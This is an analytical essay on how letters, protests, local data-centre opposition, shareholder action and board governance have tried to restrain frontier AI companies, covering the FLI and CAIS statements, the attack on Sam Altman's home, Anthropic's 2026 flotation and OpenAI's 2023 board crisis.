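In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explained that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak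 and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

The leading developers continued their work. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in July Musk launched a new AI developer, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter on the same occasion and did not say that it had changed OpenAI's plans. The letter threatened no penalty, and a company that paused alone would have given its rivals a six-month advantage.

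In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three leading companies signed, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signing was easy because the statement contained no demands on any particular company. Two months later, leading developers made safety promises to the White House, but the government had asked for those directly.

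The sentence had more success with public opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with its wording in a poll that July. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and few people seem to have looked into the subject further. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both 2023 statements.

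The Future of Life Institute's next big statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, was far more demanding. It called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories, who included five Nobel laureates, as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the institute's own list later reached 134,015.

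No leading developer gave up the goal of superintelligence in response. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since concentrated on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In September 2026 its policy director called for immediate limits on this practice in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). In November FLI published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Other campaigners have objected to Anthropic's sale of shares.

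Naming one company makes it harder for that company to ignore the criticism. But targeting a single company also raises the problem of substitution again, since OpenAI and Google could continue the work if Anthropic stopped.

### Protests on the street

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 to campaign for a pause in frontier AI development, held a protest in London in the summer of 2025 that drew a few dozen people. At the end of February 2026 it returned with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. They marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report in the AI news publication Transformer, puts the peak crowd at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards.

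PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but many marchers had come for other reasons. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were angry that AI companies used artists' work, and others worried about data centres' water use. The protesters whom Transformer's reporter asked had not followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though it had filled the news that week. The organisers had evidently reached people beyond the usual AI specialists.

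In March a group called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The group wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did too, a more modest demand than FLI's. This avoids the main weakness of the 2023 letter, because a company would not fall behind its rivals by agreeing. But a company could also agree and then change nothing until all the others had agreed.

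In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the Stop the AI Race protest, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest does not put pressure on a company, but that "coming every day" and being annoying might. The strikes drew press and online attention, but development continued.

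Turnout has since grown unevenly. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen protesters in September. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 to a rally on 21 November. Two weeks later, hundreds joined Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion in London to demand regulation and a halt to data centre expansion. These crowds are still small, although most people in polls say they support the cause.

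Other organisers are trying to draw support from existing followings. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October, with partners that included a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its leaders are online video makers who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them, though that figure is weak evidence of how many people would act.

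### Parliament, town halls and customers

ControlAI, a campaign group, took the extinction argument to British politicians. With a team of three, it persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. This suggests that the argument can persuade legislators in private meetings even if it does not draw large crowds to protests. But backbenchers risk little by making a public statement, and the government's promised AI bill has stalled. AI companies and their allies also had more than 530 meetings with the government at ministerial level, and outnumbered all other voices by almost nine to one.

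Local opposition to data centres has had the largest measurable effects, though the people involved mostly were not campaigning about AI. By early 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, mainly because of water use, noise and electricity bills. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped a project. Across the country, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

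Unlike FLI's signatories, these residents had a nearby official with the power to refuse a permit. The sums need some caution because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. A developer turned away by one county can apply to build in another, so a refusal in a single town is more likely to move a data centre than to stop it. If refusals became common enough everywhere, they would slow the growth of computing power for all the leading AI companies at once, and no rival could fill the gap.

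Consumer pressure is harder to measure. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) records growing press attention in early 2026 to QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, but the boycott's effect on OpenAI is unclear. In the best related survey, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of people in Britain said they deliberately limit their use of AI, mainly because of privacy and security. This is not a boycott, because they had no common demand that a company could meet to win them back, and it gives companies no particular reason to be more careful about catastrophic risk.

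### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people, apparently unconnected to him, for shooting at the house.

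PauseAI, which already barred its members from breaking the law, said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting in an open forum does not make somebody a member or show that the organisation encouraged him, but the connection damaged a small group whose central claim is that AI companies may kill everyone.

It was also the second such alarm in a few months. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist from another group, Stop AI, had allegedly made. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence then too.

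Many people outside the movement reacted differently. Some posted jokes about the petrol bomb or offered to contribute to the suspect's bail. They seemed angrier about billionaires than about extinction. For campaigners, this was awkward evidence that hostility to AI executives had spread well beyond the movement and that they could not control it.

Researchers who study protest call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, told Transformer in 2025 that radicals can help by drawing attention to an issue, but that violence can bring down a whole movement. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as an example of radicals helping. The public disliked them, yet more moderate groups made progress on home insulation. Blocking a road is much less extreme than attacking a family's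 home, so the example offers little reassurance about the effects of such attacks.

PauseAI's rally seven months later suggests that the attack did not stop the movement from growing. The attack's effect on donors, politicians and potential recruits is harder to judge. There is no sign that it made OpenAI more cautious about its AI models. Violence is immoral, and in the yielding model it is also a poor threat, because a company that gave in could not be sure that doing so would satisfy the next attacker.

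### Which warnings make people act

In a trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores are not percentages of readers willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, which makes the trial more informative than an ordinary opinion poll.

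Trippenbach and colleagues had found the same pattern in a test with 1,063 people. Jobs and children were the strongest themes, and existential risk was the weakest in every demographic group. They suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to connect a machine takeover with their own lives. The test measured only which messages did best, so these explanations are plausible guesses. Several of the researchers also work in campaigning or communications and have a professional interest in finding messages that work.

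*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* does provide some support for the third explanation. In the experiment, which Tabi Ward led, 1,794 people received short stories about AI risks such as deepfakes and harmful chatbots. Stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than versions that described the same problem with statistics. Extinction has no victims yet, so a campaigner cannot tell that kind of story about it.

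Critics of the extinction message have long complained that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five news items about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no news, and then rated various risks.

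Reading about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second study, the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study did not reproduce this drop. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

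This is good evidence that a few doomsday headlines don't harm other causes. It doesn't rule out a slower effect, in which years of such coverage take up journalists' and legislators' time. It is also consistent with Social Change Lab's result, since a message can worry people a little without getting them to act.

### Extinction or nearer harms

Some campaigners think they should talk about what people already care about. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Parents worried about chatbots and residents angry about a data centre may come to support controls on the companies behind both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says Congress will listen to whichever groups turn up, and that safety advocates who avoid politics will find their concerns left out. *The Pro-Human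 AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is an attempt to build a broad alliance. Its supporters include trade unions and Christian groups as well as PauseAI and ControlAI.

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks building a mass movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. A large movement needs simple, stable demands, but experts keep changing their minds about which rules would make AI safer. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending an obsolete demand. People who joined because they dislike big technology companies might also push extinction off the agenda. Leicht also worries that politicians, who take public anger seriously when it looks spontaneous, might dismiss it if they learned that wealthy safety donors had paid to organise it, and that experts would share the blame for anything foolish or violent that protesters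 did.

Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists campaigning on copyright or young people campaigning against sexual images of children. That would protect the experts' reputation, but it would not obviously create any pressure about catastrophic risk, because an AI company could satisfy the artists by paying them and go on building superintelligence.

The same difficulty applies to Sherman's side roads. A company can often remove an immediate harm without reducing the existential risk, for instance by cooling its data centres with less water or keeping children off its chatbots. Campaigners who recruit people on those issues therefore need a demand that such fixes would not satisfy. One candidate is an independent regulator with power over all AI products, since parents and people worried about extinction could both use it.

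A broad alliance that comes to be seen as belonging to one party could lose supporters as well as gain them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that included real petitions. It concludes that politicising AI makes people less ready to mobilise.

On balance, the experiments favour leading with nearer harms when a campaign wants to draw a crowd, but ControlAI's experience suggests leading with existential risk when the audience is a few hundred legislators with time to listen.

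### Eggs, modified crops and the size of the prize

Small protests can still influence companies. Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied how share prices moved after protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Investors reacted more when a protest got more press coverage and when it concerned workers or consumers. In later research on boycotts, King found that companies were more likely to give in if the boycott got a lot of coverage and their reputation was already declining. That is encouraging for a group like PauseAI, which gets a lot of coverage for its size. But King and Soule also found that protests did less damage to companies that the press already covered heavily, because investors had plenty of other information about them. Protests may therefore do less damage to OpenAI, since few companies get more coverage.

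Animal welfare groups have probably run the most successful corporate campaigns of recent years. They won about 3,000 new policies from food companies in a decade, including many promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Some groups negotiated politely while others threatened bad publicity. According to Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this work, 88% of the companies whose deadlines for going cage-free had passed had made the change. Even if the true rate is somewhat lower, it is far better than the record of most voluntary promises.

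The demand was precise and cheap to meet, and outsiders could check compliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restaurant chain spends $50 million a year on eggs and that cage-free eggs cost 20% more. Agreeing would cost the chain $10 million. Refusing would carry a 50% chance of losing $30 million in customers and wasted management time, an expected loss of $15 million, so the chain agrees.

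Suppose an AI company would lose $6 billion if it delayed its next model by six months, because customers would move to its rivals. A campaign ten times as damaging as the one against the restaurant chain would threaten it with an expected loss of $150 million, or 2.5% of the cost of agreeing. With the same even chance of success, campaigners would have to threaten a loss of more than $12 billion for the expected loss to exceed that cost. Even that may not be enough if the company believes that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the world economy.

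But rivalry also gives campaigners some leverage. If a six-month delay costs $6 billion, a one-month delay costs roughly $1 billion. If residents had an even chance of delaying an essential data centre by a month, the company would face an expected loss of $500 million, and might gladly accept $100 million worth of outside safety testing to avoid it. Such pressure could plausibly win a safeguard, though not a pause. Campaigners would need to ask for something specific and be willing to drop their objection once they got it. Residents worried about their water supply have no reason to make that trade.

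European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops defeated a rich industry. In the late 1990s, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% of the public in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Between early 1998 and spring 1999, all the major supermarkets facing the campaign removed GM ingredients, and the EU then stopped approving new GM crops for several years. By 2018, European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

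Three features of that campaign matter for AI. The protests were often small and theatrical, so turnout was not decisive. Much of the public anger came from mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, and this supports Sherman's view that people can come to a cause indirectly. Campaigners mostly pressured supermarkets instead of the seed companies. A supermarket lost little by dropping an ingredient its customers did not want, whereas a seed company would have lost its main product.

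An AI campaign could similarly press the businesses that buy AI, but those businesses would find AI harder to give up than GM food. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing, while many people find AI useful every day. Campaigners could reply that a pause on training new models would leave today's products alone, as FLI stressed in 2023. Customers would then lose only future improvements. The GM campaigners also had support from Green parties in several governments, and each European country could act alone without fear of losing a strategic race, whereas American officials see AI as a contest with China. The AI industry has also prepared for a political fight. A network of pro-AI campaign funds backed by investors and AI executives claims to have raised $140 million.

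The European victory against GM crops was also local. American farmers kept planting them, but that hardly mattered to European shoppers who wanted to avoid them. A European ban on superintelligence would protect Europeans much less if an American company built it anyway.

### What the campaigns have won

There is no clear example of a frontier developer pausing training or adopting a safeguard because of a public campaign. The closest is the call for a slowdown by Amodei, Altman and Musk in September 2026, which was close to what Stop the AI Race had asked for in March. But they only made a statement, and the July hacking incident is more likely than the protests to have prompted it.

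Local opposition to data centres has more clearly changed companies' conduct, and in cases like the Pennsylvania petition, the opposition was plainly the cause. Such victories may not last if the developer returns with a better offer, and they probably do little to reduce catastrophic risk unless residents start to bargain over safety as well as water.

Public opinion may have achieved more through legislators. In 2025 Congress considered a measure that would have stopped states from making their own AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht attributes this largely to popular opposition, which Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced on the right. The vote left states able to pass laws that bind every developer, so it is relevant to catastrophic risk in a way that a protest outside one company's office is not. Organised safety campaigners deserve only a small part of the credit,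 since by Leicht's account PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's.

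## Shareholder votes and Anthropic's stock market flotation

Shareholders can act without waiting for a law, although a law can bind every AI developer at once. They can in principle replace a company's directors, and a pension fund concerned about AI can vote its shares or sell them. But founders hold most of the votes at several leading developers. Investors readily buy shares that give them almost no say, as they did in November 2026 at Anthropic's flotation, its first sale of shares to the public.

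### How a shareholder proposal works

A shareholder in a listed US company can put a request of up to 500 words on the ballot for its annual meeting. The shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, under thresholds that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set in 2020. The board usually recommends voting against the request.

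Most shareholder proposals are only advisory. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, gives the board the job of running the business, so a company can usually keep a proposal that orders directors to stop a project off the ballot. Shareholders who make proposals therefore ask for a report or a new committee. The board may ignore even a majority vote, though directors then risk losing support at the next board election.

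Founders can protect themselves further by keeping shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, and those 14 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. The founder has 140 votes and the other shareholders have 86 in total, so 14% of the shares give the founder 62% of the votes.

Meta has shares of this kind, and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly holds about 61% of its votes. A proposal he opposed would lose even if every other shareholder backed it. In 2024 a proposal for a report on misinformation from generative AI won about 17% of the vote at Meta. If everybody voted, that was about 44% of the votes Zuckerberg did not control (17 of the remaining 39 percentage points). If a fifth of the votes he did not control went unused, the proposal won about half of the rest.

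A similar proposal won about 18% of the vote the same year at Alphabet, Google's parent, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so defeats there reflect what most investors wanted. A proposal for a board committee on AI won about 10% at Amazon in 2024, and one for a report on the sources of Microsoft's AI training data won about 36% that December.

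None of these four proposals dealt with human extinction or loss of control over AI. The committee proposed at Amazon might have considered these risks, but a report on misinformation or training data would have done little about catastrophic risk even if shareholders had approved it.

A losing shareholder vote can achieve little, as Meta's record on children's safety shows. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. It had spent years resisting shareholders who raised it at annual meetings, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan.

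### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, its leaders had no extra voting power. They later arranged to get it, partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

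Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains who holds them.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
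| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. Even if the whole public voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Their actual margin would be wider, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic tells Class A holders in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

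The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and any of them could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. If most of them cannot agree on how to use that vote, it follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F vote disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Such structures are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that floated in the US in 2025 had more than one class of share. Buyers have had little reason to object, since technology companies with these structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

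The trust is the main check on Anthropic's founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this is meant to let them balance the public's interests with the shareholders'. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

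The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust depends partly on the consent of the people it oversees. Outsiders have had trouble judging how secure it is, because its governing agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's arrangements in October.

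Giving shareholders little power is not necessarily bad for safety. Many investors want products on sale sooner, and SoftBank used its money to push OpenAI towards a for-profit structure. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt them financially. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and it has chosen not to build image and video generators so that it can use the computing power for research and safety. The first decision bears on catastrophic risk much more directly than the second. Shareholders would struggle to reverse either decision, but they would also struggle to make the company more cautious.

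### A prospectus that warns of extinction

Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The list of risks fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), while SpaceX's list took 38 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's flotation.

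One of the risks is that Anthropic's models could advance too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place. Another is that AI systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention. Anthropic also points out that a serious accident at a rival could damage Anthropic's own business.

US law requires companies to disclose what could hurt an investment, and investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed, so these warnings are not a concession to campaigners. The list is long, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

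The business plan reveals more about Anthropic's intentions. Mowshowitz reads it as centred on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals. Anthropic will keep its September promise about outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### The attempts to stop the sale

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's public pension funds, wrote to Anthropic in mid-October asking it to pause the flotation until it had resolved concerns about its governance, its safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic contacted him within days, according to a post on X relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds,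 also urged caution. In November, officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to reconcile its warnings of catastrophe with its plan to sell shares, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026).

Investors usually have the most bargaining power just before a company takes their money, but Anthropic had enough cash to wait. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It still had a use for more money, because it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A few pension funds could threaten the share sale only if many other buyers also stayed away.

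On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped promises to pause on its own.

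According to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They included the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of PauseAI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few signatories run AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

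This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. It also made it hard to agree on a demand, since PauseAI and Verdon want opposite things. The statement urges people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but names no policy the company could adopt to satisfy its critics.

The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any flotation in history (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares were offered at $83 and began trading at $111.50 on 19 November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows. At the closing price, the same shares would have raised about $14 billion more. The critics may have put off some buyers, but many others wanted the shares.

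Sam Altman has said that floating OpenAI on the stock market would be unwise. A private company avoids shareholder proposals and doesn't have to publish a long list of risks. But its large investors can still bargain with it privately, and OpenAI's investors helped to bring Altman back as chief executive in 2023.

### Selling shares or voting them

*The Impact of Impact Investing*, by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, examines what happens when some investors refuse to own a company. The remaining investors have to hold more of it than they otherwise would, and they demand a higher return for the less balanced portfolio. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to raise money.

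In a simplified version of their model, the increase is

*P* × *w* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *q* / (1 − *q*),

where *P* is the extra return that shares usually earn over safe assets, *w* is the share of the stock market that the shunned companies make up, *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies, and *q* is the fraction of investors' money that shuns them.

Suppose AI developers make up 5% of the market, their correlation with other shares is 0.8, and shares usually earn 6 percentage points more than safe assets. If investors with 10% of all the money refuse to own the developers, the developers' cost of capital rises by 0.012 percentage points. On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic's flotation raised, that is about $10 million a year, which is less than the company's revenue for an hour and a half in the third quarter. Raising the cost by a full percentage point would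 require investors with about 90% of all the money to refuse.

Berk and van Binsbergen likewise conclude that the effect is too small to change companies' investment decisions, and advise concerned investors to keep their shares and use their votes. Their model leaves out stigma. A well-publicised sale might embarrass a company in front of its staff or regulators, even if it barely affects the share price.

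In *Exit versus Voice*, Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare selling shares with voting them when a company harms people outside it. If most investors care at least somewhat about others, voting produces the best result for society and selling does not. Voting does better because someone with a small stake loses very little when profits fall, so even a slight concern for others can decide their vote. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, although it usually falls short of the best result.

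An invented example shows how this might apply to AI. A saver has $100,000, of which $2,000 is in shares of one AI developer. Delaying the developer's next model would cut its share price by 10% and cost the saver $200. If the delay also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that wiped out all the savings by half a percentage point, that would be worth $500 to the saver on average, so the saver should vote for the delay. A founder with the same wealth but 90% of it in the company would lose $9,000 for the same $500 benefit.

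If rivals took up the work and restored three quarters of the risk, the saver's benefit would fall to $125, less than the cost, and the saver might no longer support the delay. But savers who own the whole market through an index fund also own the listed rivals and could support the same delay at each of them. Shareholder votes could therefore, in principle, restrain several competitors at once without a law.

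That would require votes that can change a company's decisions, but public shareholders cannot outvote the people in charge at any of the five leading developers. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. Elon Musk kept control of SpaceX when it floated in June, and OpenAI has no public shareholders. Hart's case for voting is therefore little use with Anthropic, which he publicly criticised.

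Shareholder votes may be more useful at Amazon and Microsoft, because their founders cannot block a proposal and the companies own much of the computing power that AI developers rent. A proposal could ask both companies to rent chips for training the most capable models only to developers that accept outside safety testing. The 2024 results suggest that it would lose at first, but it would at least be relevant to catastrophic risk and to more than one developer.

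### What investors have changed so far

No safety measure at a frontier developer can yet be credited to a shareholder vote. Levine secured a conversation with Anthropic, but the company still went public about five weeks after his letter. Giving Anthropic's founders a majority of the votes reduced outside investors' influence, and that decision probably matters most for the company's future conduct.

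The flotation forced Anthropic to disclose more about its finances, its plans and the dangers it sees, and the company must keep reporting for as long as the public can trade its shares. This change resulted from securities law rather than investors' concerns about safety. The disclosures reduce catastrophic risk only if a regulator, a journalist or a court uses them.

Shareholders may eventually find a lawsuit more useful than a vote. Delaware law lets investors with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. At the first day's closing price, that was fewer than 21,000 Anthropic shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. Directors have wide discretion in balancing the two, so a suit would be more likely to reveal internal documents than to stop the company from training a model.

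## OpenAI's board and its restructuring, 2023 to 2026

Investors in OpenAI originally had even less formal say than investors in Anthropic, because a charity controlled the business. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive but had to reinstate him within five days. The company later found it harder to resist two state attorneys general, although they owned no shares.

### A charity in charge of a business

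OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money for computing power than donors would give, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its legal duty to the mission, not to the investors. OpenAI advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation".

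OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the charity. In principle, the board could withhold a dangerous model or even close the business without the consent of anyone who stood to lose money.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he left the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

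Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That sale was now in doubt, so employees stood to lose money too. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman their own new AI laboratory.

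On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

The board had acted within its legal powers, as the law firm WilmerHale concluded in a review the following March. But it depended on investors for money, and after the letter it had almost no staff behind it. If it had refused to give way, it would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built the same models at Microsoft (in the substitution model, *s* was close to 1). One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission.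 That argument would have been stronger if the collapse had also meant an end to the work.

These five days are a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision so little that staff had little reason to side with them. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept more support, but it would still have needed someone to fund the company's computing.

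### The investors' deadline and the plan to free the business

Investors made their next contributions conditional on OpenAI restructuring. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, which they could ask for back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The following spring SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

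In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The charity that controlled it would give up control in exchange for shares. OpenAI's leaders said that they needed the change to raise enough money and that a richer charity would serve the mission better.

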